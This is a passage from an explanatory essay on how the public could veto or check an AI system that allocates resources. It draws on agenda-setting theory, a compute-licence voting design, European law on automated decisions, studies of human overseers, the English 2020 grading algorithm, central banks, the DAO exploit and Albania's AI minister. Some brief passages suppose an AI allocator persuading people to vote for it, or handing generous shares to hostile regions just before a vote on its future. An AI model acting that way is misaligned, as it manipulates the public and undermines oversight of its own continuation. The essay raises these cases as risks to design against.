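The exact limits of 80 and 55 assume that citizens dislike overspending by ten points as much as underspending by ten points. If the middle citizen disliked overspending twice as much as underspending, the most the machine could get with a fallback of 20 would be just under 65. The model also assumes that everyone votes, that they vote only once, and that the official knows what they want. A school superintendent could only guess what voters want, but an AI system could estimate it much more accurately from surveys and past votes.

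In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal extended the model to uncertain turnout and to repeated elections, which an official can exploit. Suppose low turnout gives an extreme proposal a 30 per cent chance of passing in each election. If the official may submit it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 66 per cent. A veto is therefore worth little without a waiting period before a rejected proposal can return.

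### Drafting the options and setting the fallback

Citizens could respond to a proposal of 79 per cent by demanding a larger majority. If approval took four votes out of five, the citizen who wants 40 per cent would also have to agree, and the machine could get only just under 60. A rival proposal of 50 per cent would do more, because it beats 79, 60 and every other share in a straight vote. The right to put an alternative on the ballot can therefore be worth more than a stronger veto.

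This works because the citizens disagree about only one number. A real plan has thousands, and when several are on the ballot together, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. A modest version would let a jury amend the few most disputed parts of the machine's plan, then put the original and amended plans to a vote. In the terms of the Democracy Levels, that would give citizens some power to specify options as well as the power to decide.

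Somebody other than the drafter should choose the fallback before anyone has seen the proposal. A good candidate is the last plan that citizens approved, updated for population and prices. This avoids both an empty budget and the automatic renewal of a plan that nobody has voted for in years. But after an earthquake, that plan might be close to useless, and voters would have to accept almost any plan the system proposed.

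The fallback also has to work when it is needed. If citizens reject a new schedule for the electricity grid, the old one may rely on a power station that has since closed. Somebody must keep the old schedule usable, and that shouldn't be the system that proposes replacements. If neglect reduced the value of the fallback from 45 to 20 in the investment example, the machine's limit would rise from 55 to 80 without anybody changing a law.

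### Paying to run or stop a system

Some designs replace the occasional referendum with continuous control. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that citizens control an AI system by controlling how much computing time it gets. Each round would work as follows:

1. Independent testers certify a safety ceiling, which is the most computing time the system may have however popular it is. The organisation that runs the system publishes the thresholds for approval and puts down a deposit.
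2. People with a stake in the system, whose identities somebody has verified, contribute credits either to authorise it or to halt it. The system has no credits of its own.
3. At the deadline, a program takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares each total.
4. The system may run only if its counted support reaches a minimum and exceeds the counted objections by a set margin. Starting a system takes a larger margin than continuing one.
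5. Net support determines how much computing time the system gets, up to the ceiling. The time comes as a signed digital licence that the chips themselves check, and they stop when it runs out.
6. An audit or a court-like process then decides whether the system did harm. If it did, the deposit goes to the objectors it harmed, and a new round begins.

The formula in step 3 comes from quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl devised as a way to pay for public goods. If people contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, their side counts as

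(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Suppose five supporters of a system give 4 credits each and one objector gives 36. The square root of each supporter's credits is 2. These roots add up to 10, and squaring that total gives 100 points of support. The objector's root is 6, which gives 36 points against. The objector gave more credits than the five supporters combined, but the system runs because more people want it. In ordinary quadratic funding, a project with those five supporters would receive 100 in money, 20 from them and 80 from a matching fund. In the version that Chandra and colleagues propose, net support buys computing time. If each point were worth ten hours, the net support of 64 points would release 640 hours, but a safety ceiling would limit the system to 500.

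The result changes if the same 36 credits come from more people. Suppose the system needs net support of 50 to start and 20 to continue.

| Who objects | Counted objections | Net support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 36 | 36 | 64 | It can start |
| Two people give 18 each | 72 | 28 | It can continue but couldn't start |
| Four people give 9 each | 144 | −44 | It must stop |

The formula is designed to do this, because four objectors should count for more than one. But one objector who posed as four people would also count as 144 and could shut the system down without spending an extra credit. In general, splitting a sum equally among *k* identities multiplies its weight by *k*. A company could do the same on the other side with a few hundred invented supporters.

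Chandra and colleagues assume that each participant is a distinct, verified person, and leave it to others to ensure this. Identity checks wouldn't stop the objector from giving three friends 9 credits each and asking them to object, because all four would be real people. Chandra and colleagues also rely on outside safeguards to deal with collusion.

The formula also reduces the influence of wealth without removing it. A lone objector needs 100 credits to match five supporters who spent 20 between them, but somebody with 400 credits could outvote them four times over. Giving everybody the same number of credits would help, though the design doesn't require it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the formula only partly corrects for wealth, and that people's willingness to contribute isn't the same as their welfare.

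Romer and Rosenthal's problem also remains. Participants can start or stop the system but can't change its rule. If a town relies on the system to schedule ambulances, and stopping it means going back to a paper list, people may keep authorising a rule they dislike. The organisation that runs the system also commits to the thresholds before the contributions come in, so it could choose a low one. It would be better for a regulator or an elected body to set them. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the cryptographic key that signs the licences has the final say, because the chips accept any licence signed with it, whatever the contributions add up to.

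They say the design needs a community with clear boundaries, harm that people can reverse, real disagreement, outcomes that somebody can check, and a system whose effects grow with its computing time. They rate it a strong fit for blockchain treasuries, shared scientific computing, open-source software maintenance and the sharing of municipal or grid resources, and a medium fit for public services such as benefits. They exclude weapons, personal assistants and general-purpose chatbots.

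An allocator for a whole economy would meet few of these conditions. Its community would include everyone, and it couldn't undo the death of a patient on a waiting list. Limiting its computing time would also give citizens little control. Splitting twelve units between two towns takes a fraction of a second, and halving the computing time allowed would not change the split.

Chandra and colleagues prove several results about their design, including that, if participants know one another's preferences, it authorises a system exactly when the counted support is high enough. They report no trial with a deployed system and leave open what happens if the system persuades people to vote for it. Their advice on halting applies beyond their own design. They recommend a pause with a review and a fair hearing instead of an instant off-switch, because an organisation is more likely to accept a pause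 and because an instant switch would attract manipulators.

### Legal rights against automated decisions

European law already lets people challenge some automated decisions, mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the article restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome.

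A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. European data protection authorities have said since 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review. An official who has to follow the software's result, like the delegate in Australia's home-care scheme, would probably not meet that test.

The EU's Court of Justice has widened the protection twice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it considered SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Although lenders decided who got a loan, the court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if they relied heavily on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the agency and the lender then have to comply with Article 22. Without this ruling, an organisation could have avoided the law by having one company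 calculate a score and another act on it.

The second case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating. In February 2025 the court ruled that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The company doesn't have to publish the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

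An explanation of this kind could help somebody find a wrong entry in their record, but it wouldn't give them any say in whether, for example, their postcode should count. A successful complaint can also have a very narrow effect. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority stopped the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a person who had complained for automated decisions without their consent, but the order covered only that person's data (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*).

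Regulators can go further when many people complain. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for example for taking detours. The authority said the software had also permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies automating permanent removals, says its policies include human review, and is appealing. The case grew out of reports by 171 French drivers to a human rights organisation, according to Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*.

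A fine of that size can lead a company to change its rules for everyone, so the GDPR can do more than provide individual remedies. But the regulator decides whether to act, and it can be slow. Some of the deactivations dated from 2018. The fine also doesn't compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action on their behalf.

Article 22 would give citizens little control over an economy-wide allocator. A parliament could authorise the system by law, which is one of the article's three exceptions, though the law would have to include safeguards. Many of the allocator's decisions also wouldn't be about individual people. If it sent all twelve units to town A, no resident of town B would have an automated decision to contest.

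Governments are also changing the rules. Since February 2026 the United Kingdom has allowed most significant automated decisions if certain safeguards are in place, and has kept the stricter approach only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In the EU, national governments agreed their position on GDPR reform in October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They can't negotiate the final text until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

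The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide on jobs or public benefits, to put people in charge of overseeing it. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* explains that these overseers must be able to understand and question the output, and to disregard, override or reverse it. The Act also requires that they can stop the system and that they know people tend to trust machines too much.

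These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed them by adopting the AI part of a larger package, as the Society for Computers & Law notes in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and benefits, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

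Both laws mainly protect individuals. A person can ask for a human to review her case, and an overseer can reverse the result, but neither law lets the public reject the rule that produced it. That power stays with parliaments and the organisations that run the systems.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

The AI Act's approach works only if overseers can tell when the machine is wrong. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green doubted that they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They often follow bad advice, and when they override the software, they often make the decision worse.

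Green thought these policies could do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to show evidence that it suits its task and that the planned oversight works. He also proposed that the public should then be able to review that evidence. This would move the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the system, which is closer to a collective veto.

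Newer studies largely support him. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the system.

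Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied decisions by American judges, who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 per cent did better, on both accuracy and fairness. So the power to override can help when some officials use it, but giving it to every official may increase the number of mistakes.

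Suppose software gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong. An overseer corrects 4 of those 10 but also reverses 9 of the 90 that were right, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 15. The people helped by the four corrections would be grateful, and a newspaper could tell their stories, but the other nine might never learn that the software had decided in their favor.

Some evidence counts against Green. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could weigh the score against information from the call and the family's records.

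That may explain part of the difference. A worker who has spoken to the family has information that the software lacks, while participants in an experiment often see only a short profile. The assessors in Australia's home-care scheme interview each applicant, so they are more like the hotline workers, which strengthens the case for letting them override the result. The government could test this by letting some assessors override the algorithm for a year and having independent clinicians review a sample of the cases without knowing how each was decided.

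An agency could also keep testing its overseers by adding a few deliberately wrong results to those they review, before any take effect. If the overseers caught 8 out of 10, the public would have some reason to rely on them, but if they caught only 2, the agency would need another safeguard.

### How protest overturned England's exam grades

Nobody in England had a formal right to veto the algorithm that graded school leavers in 2020, but students forced its withdrawal in four days. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. It asked the exam regulator, Ofqual, to award grades that roughly matched the national pattern of earlier years.

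Teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so for most classes it relied on the ranking. The algorithm predicted the spread of grades from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in order of rank.

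Leaving the adjustment aside, if two of a school's 20 maths students usually got As, the algorithm would give As only to this year's top two, even if their teachers thought five deserved one. If nobody at the school had earned the highest grade in three years, even an exceptional student was unlikely to get it. Classes of five or fewer received their teachers' grades because there was too little data for a reliable statistical estimate. Private schools gained more from this exception because small classes were more common there.

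When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had recommended, and more than 3 per cent were at least two grades lower. Students could not appeal directly and had to persuade their schools to appeal for them. The government promised appeals based on mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew the criteria within hours of publishing them on 15 August. Students demonstrated outside the education ministry and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August ministers gave way, and each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

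Appeals would have been the wrong remedy even if they had worked. If the algorithm had marked a student down because of her school's past results, her record contained no error to correct. She objected to the rule itself, as did everyone else whose grades depended on other people's results. Scottish ministers had abandoned a similar system six days earlier, which showed English students that protest could work.

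The protesters also had advantages that citizens of an AI-run economy might lack. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Ofqual had published its method, so journalists could explain within hours why a good student at a poor school had lost out. If an allocator changed people's shares a little each day, there would be no single moment when everyone could compare results. Older people who each received a home-care budget on a different date would find it much harder to see that they shared a complaint.

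Above all, the students had a good fallback. Schools had already submitted teachers' grades for every student, so ministers could switch to those at once. If the only alternative had been no grades, the students would have been like voters choosing between 79 per cent and 20.

The fallback also caused problems. The share of A-level entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 28 per cent under the algorithm to 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent the year before. Students with cautious teachers did worse than equally good students with generous ones. Universities had already filled many courses using the first results, and some asked students to wait a year. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine, to make room for the rest. If patients overturned a rule for allocating kidneys in the same way, the government could not simply raise the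 number of kidneys, so every patient who moved up the list would move someone else down.

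## Do protected rules work better, and do people accept them?

English ministers abandoned the grading rule within days of the results, the kind of reversal that supporters of insulation want to prevent. Many governments have given up the power to intervene this way in monetary policy, and economists have spent more than thirty years comparing the outcomes.

### Independent central banks and inflation

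In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank's independence on a scale of 1 to 4, based on questions such as who appointed its board and whether it had to finance the government's deficits. Eight of the countries are enough to show the pattern and one exception to it.

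| Country | Independence score | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7% |
| Belgium | 2 | 4.1% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |

In a straight-line fit across all sixteen countries, inflation is about 1.6 percentage points lower for each extra point of independence. Such differences add up over time. At 7 per cent inflation a year, prices nearly quadruple in twenty years, but at 3 per cent they don't quite double. Alesina and Summers found no link between independence and average growth or unemployment, so the countries with independent banks seemed to get lower inflation without giving up growth or jobs.

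Wider samples gave mixed results. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence. Legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation. The law gives little protection if the president can replace any governor who acts on it. Turkey's central bank had been legally independent since 2001, but President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, although the worldwide rise in energy prices contributed.

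Economists still disagree about how much central bank independence lowers inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared 62 countries and found that independence no longer predicted inflation once they allowed for differences such as openness to trade. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found that journals had favoured strong results, but an effect remained after they corrected for this bias. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found that legal independence also went with lower inflation in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, and more so in democracies.

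### Do stable countries choose independent banks?

None of these comparisons rules out a common cause for low inflation and independent central banks. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, for example, had reason to want both. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where banks and other lenders are strong, they protect the central bank politically because they lose from inflation, and that its independence lasts only as long as they protect it. Salter (2026), in *Cook Case Tests The Limits Of Fed Independence*, credits the rule of law instead, since countries that respect it tend to keep prices stable.

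A sudden change in one country helps to separate these explanations. On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, Britain's new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Bond prices soon implied that investors had lowered their long-run inflation expectations by roughly half a percentage point. British respect for law and memories of past inflation can't have changed that week. However, investors were also learning about the new government, and British inflation was already below 3 per cent.

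Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, collected records of meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. He used President Nixon's campaign for low interest rates before the 1972 election to estimate the effects of political pressure. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raised prices by about 7 or 8 per cent in the long run and did not increase output. The estimate depends heavily on one president, but it fits the commitment argument well, because people who expected the bank to give in raised their forecasts of inflation.

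Independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the figures for the sixteen countries suggest. It didn't prevent the inflation after the Covid-19 pandemic. Salter calls that inflation the worst in four decades and complains that nobody at the Federal Reserve lost a job over it.

### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The United States is now testing how well the law protects central bankers from dismissal. President Trump is the first president to try to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. Since August 2025 he has tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies the allegation and says Trump wants to force the bank to cut interest rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

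On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Trump couldn't remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook for now. A president needs cause to dismiss a governor, and must first give her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The court left open whether the allegation against Cook would be sufficient cause. AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) explains that on the same day the court let presidents dismiss the heads of other agencies at will.

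The White House then set up a committee of three, including Trump's chief economic adviser, to consider the charge. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, and said in November that Cook wouldn't attend its hearing. The hearing is due on 14 December, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Cook is still voting, and in October she was one of two members of the rate-setting committee who wanted to raise rates at once. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed* reports that November's elections gave Democrats the power to block Trump's nominees, which leaves him one seat short of a majority on the board.

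The Federal Reserve has kept its independence so far because of one judge's vote, an election result and a governor who refused to leave. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history, which it traced back to national banks of the early nineteenth century. An agency that Congress created to run an AI allocator would lack that history, so the president could probably dismiss its heads at will and appoint people who would change the settings.

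### Rules that were meant to last

Every central bank in these studies worked under a law that legislators could change. Even the treaty that protects the European Central Bank allows its signatories to amend it if they all agree. The studies therefore compare degrees of independence and can't show whether an irrevocable rule would do better still.

Argentina came closer to trying one. After inflation of more than 2,000 per cent in 1990, its congress fixed the peso at one US dollar by law in 1991 and required the central bank to back it with foreign reserves. The rule worked at first, and inflation was below 5 per cent by 1994. But when the dollar rose and Brazil devalued its currency in 1999, Argentina's exports became too expensive, and the government couldn't let the peso fall. By late 2001 unemployment was above 18 per cent and the government had frozen bank accounts. After deadly riots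 and a default on the public debt, congress abandoned the fixed rate in January 2002, and the peso lost about 70 per cent of its value within months.

People had signed mortgages and business loans in dollars because they trusted the rule. Those debts made the promise more believable while it lasted, but much more painful to break. A country that organised its hospitals and pensions around an unchangeable allocator could end up in a similar position.

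Central banks are also a poor guide to dividing resources. Almost everyone prefers low inflation to high inflation, even though a rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers. Towns A and B have no such shared preference when they divide twelve units.

Australia's Commonwealth Grants Commission, an independent body set up in 1933, recommends how to divide the revenue from a national sales tax so that every state can afford a similar standard of public services. Its formula gives less to states that can raise more revenue themselves. Western Australia's share fell during a mining boom, and in 2015–16 the state got 30 cents for every dollar that an equal split per person would have given it.

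The state's politicians campaigned against the formula for years, although the commission had applied it correctly. In 2018 the federal parliament set a minimum of 70 cents from 2022 and 75 cents from 2024, and promised the other states extra money so that none would lose. The commission had kept politicians out of the calculation for decades, but couldn't once a state with enough votes felt cheated. Parliament may well have been wrong to give in, but the dispute was about how much richer states owe poorer ones, and parliament had every right to decide that.

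### Payments that officials couldn't skim

Welfare payments provide better evidence about tamper-resistance than central banks do. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested a new way of paying public-works wages and pensions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Officials had often kept some of the money. Under the new system, recipients identified themselves with a fingerprint and a smartcard before collecting it. The state introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so the researchers could compare places that had them with places that didn't yet.

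People with the new system got their money faster and lost less of it to corruption, and the great majority preferred it. The system kept the same rule on who deserved what, and its cards only made that rule harder to break.

The same researchers found worse results in Jharkhand, another Indian state, where shops began to require fingerprints for subsidised food. Theft didn't fall, and people who hadn't registered an identity number beforehand lost 10 per cent of their benefits on average. When the government later used the fingerprint records to decide how much grain each shop should get, theft dropped sharply, but so did the amount of food reaching people entitled to it. A system that prevents theft by shopkeepers can still turn away hungry people whose records are incomplete, so someone needs the power to override it.

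### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", is the best-known attempt to govern a fund by code alone. It ran on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, it sold voting tokens for about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund, and a program would pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, the program took priority over any description of it.

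Members who disagreed with a decision could withdraw their share into a new fund, and this way out contained the flaw. Slightly simplified, when a member with 10 ether asked to leave, the program

1. checked that her balance was 10;
2. sent her 10 ether;
3. changed her balance to zero.

On 17 June an attacker used an account that was a small program. As soon as the program received the ether in step 2, it sent another request to leave. The fund hadn't reached step 3, so its records still showed a balance of 10, and it paid again. The attacker repeated this until they had taken about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented the theft.

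The tamper-resistant program had done exactly what its code specified, and nobody had broken into the system or altered the rule. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this made the money lawfully theirs. A delay that the designers had built in for another purpose saved the investors. Money in a new fund had to stay there for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

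Ethereum's developers wrote a version of its software that would move the money to an account from which the investors could reclaim it. They held an informal poll in which votes were weighted by how much ether each voter held. About 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, but they represented only around one-twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to the new version. A minority refused on principle and kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money.

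The supposedly unchangeable rule had lasted less than three months. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so many of the people who decided on the reversal stood to get their own money back. In November 2017 somebody accidentally disabled a program shared by users of a digital wallet called Parity, freezing about 514,000 ether, also worth around $150 million at the time. The users asked for a similar repair, but an informal vote went against them the following April, and the money stayed frozen. With no agreed procedure for exceptions, people with similar losses got opposite results.

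Supporters of irrevocability can point out that nobody had to accept the reversal. Anyone who disliked it could stay on Ethereum Classic, and everyone who owned ether at the time of the split had the same amount on both records. This worked because the split copied a list of balances. Physical resources can't be copied, so if half a country rejected a change to its allocator, the two halves couldn't each have the whole electricity grid or the same donor kidney.

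### Albania's virtual minister

According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised in September 2025 that the AI minister, Diella, would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella would be a useful test of the case for insulation if it chose contractors without human discretion, but more than a year later it hasn't begun to do so.

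Diella helps people apply for public services online, which has replaced an old system of bribing officials for quick documents, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. But ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the procurement agency's director said Diella's role in tenders was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

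Diella isn't legally a minister either. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees behind its appointment, but the court refused on 8 October 2026, with two judges dissenting. In its reasons, published a month later, the court described Diella as a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The judges added that software cannot create or transfer public powers, and that it must be possible to suspend such a system if someone may have manipulated its data. The official who holds the legal power remains responsible for anything done with the system's help, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026).

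The corruption case at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, has continued. In December 2025 prosecutors took measures against eight people, including the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. Prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, but nobody had been indicted by that month. The state has seized about €40 million in assets. Karçanaj has since left her post and must report regularly to the prosecutors.

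The tenders under investigation don't include the one for Diella, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone has misused the platform itself. The case therefore doesn't prove that an AI system can't reduce corruption. But such a system would have to deal with the alleged methods. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect officials wrote unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, and that members of the group threatened rival bidders until they withdrew their appeals.

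Suppose an official wants a friend's company to win a contract for a data centre. The official requires every bidder to have built three data centres in Albania, which only the friend's company has done. A machine that scored the bids impartially would still choose that company. If a competitor's owner had already received death threats and withdrawn, the machine would have even less information. Software could help by flagging criteria that only one company meets, but somebody outside the agency would have to see the warning and be free to act on it.

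Elsewhere, simpler technology has improved procurement without deciding who wins the contract. Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues (2016) studied the move to online bidding for public works in India and Indonesia. The governments didn't pay less, but roads in India were better and projects in Indonesia had shorter delays, apparently because good companies from other regions could now compete.

Taking discretion away from officials can also backfire. In an experiment with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2021) gave some officers more freedom from the auditors who had to approve their purchases. Those officers paid 9 per cent less for goods of the same quality, partly because some auditors had been holding up payments. The approval rule, which was meant to stop corruption, had been costing more than the corruption it prevented. However, the officers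 were buying ordinary things such as paper and printer ink, where cheating is less profitable than in a contract for a data centre.

### Who accepts a machine's decision?

A rule that works well might still fail if people refuse to live under it. Most surveys find that people's views on using AI depend on the task. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults where AI should play a role. About 70 per cent said it should play at least a small role in detecting fraud in government benefit claims, but about 60 per cent said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

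Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to rate three ways of setting the European Union's budget on how much say citizens had, how fair the process was and how good the results would be. Politicians alone scored best on citizens' say. Politicians and AI together did about as well as politicians alone on the process and the results, while AI alone did worst. People seemed willing to let AI help with the budget as long as someone they could vote out made the decision.

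Averages can hide the views of the people who depend on a system. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept more mistakes in welfare decisions if AI made the decisions faster. Most people would tolerate a modest loss of accuracy, but those who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

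A government that set the balance between speed and accuracy by opinion poll would therefore probably get it wrong for the people most affected. Suppose 80 per cent of people who don't claim benefits accept a faster but less accurate system, and only 40 per cent of claimants do. If one person in ten is a claimant, the poll will show 76 per cent in favour. Claimants have good reason to be more wary, since a wrong refusal could cost them a month's rent, while everyone else would mainly notice the savings.

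The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in Britain about AI. Some 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with it, and 88 per cent thought it important for the government or a regulator to be able to stop a system that risked serious harm. Half didn't feel that decisions about AI reflected their views and values. The questions covered AI in general, so the answers can't show how people would react to an allocator that had just cut their own share.

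### A slight adjustment

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well school students had done in a maths test. Participants could rely on a statistical model or their own judgement, and earned more for accurate predictions. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

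In the first experiment, 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly. The second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the predictions.

| Largest change allowed, in percentile points | Participants who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 71% |
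| 10 | 71% |

Participants who could adjust the model also made better predictions, because more of them used it and their adjustments couldn't do much damage. This result is attractive for someone who runs a reliable system, because a little control persuades people to use a tool that is better than their own judgement.

The same result is worrying when the system allocates something. Suppose 1,000 people apply for help at home, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 60 gets it. An official who can move each score by 10 points could change the outcome for about 200 applicants, compared with about 40 if the limit were 2 points. If officials behaved like Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants, they would be almost as content with the 2-point limit, so an agency that wanted them to cooperate but have little influence would choose it.

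That comparison is limited because the participants were predicting test results for money, and their answers affected nobody else. An official who has just interviewed a patient may care more about the difference between 2 points and 10. The applicants could not adjust anything in either case.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

People accept a system if they go along with it, and a survey can measure how many do. Legitimacy, as philosophers use the word, is a system's right to decide for people. A system can have one without the other. For example, patients might resent a fair rule for allocating kidneys because most of them would still have to wait.

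Being heard can make people more accepting of a decision even if it doesn't change the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter settled the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. An allocator could produce the same effect by inviting comments and ignoring them, at least until people found out.

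Whether people accept a decision also depends on whether it favours them. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) told 590 people about an algorithm that screened online workers and what it had decided about each of them. People thought the algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their judgment more than learning that it was heavily biased against some groups. If an allocator favours 60 per cent of the population, a survey could therefore find that most people call it fair.

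The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). If a power causes people to believe it is justified, their belief doesn't count in its favour. An allocator that also ran the schools and the news could easily fail this test. So could one that, just before a vote on its future, gave generous shares to regions where it was unpopular.

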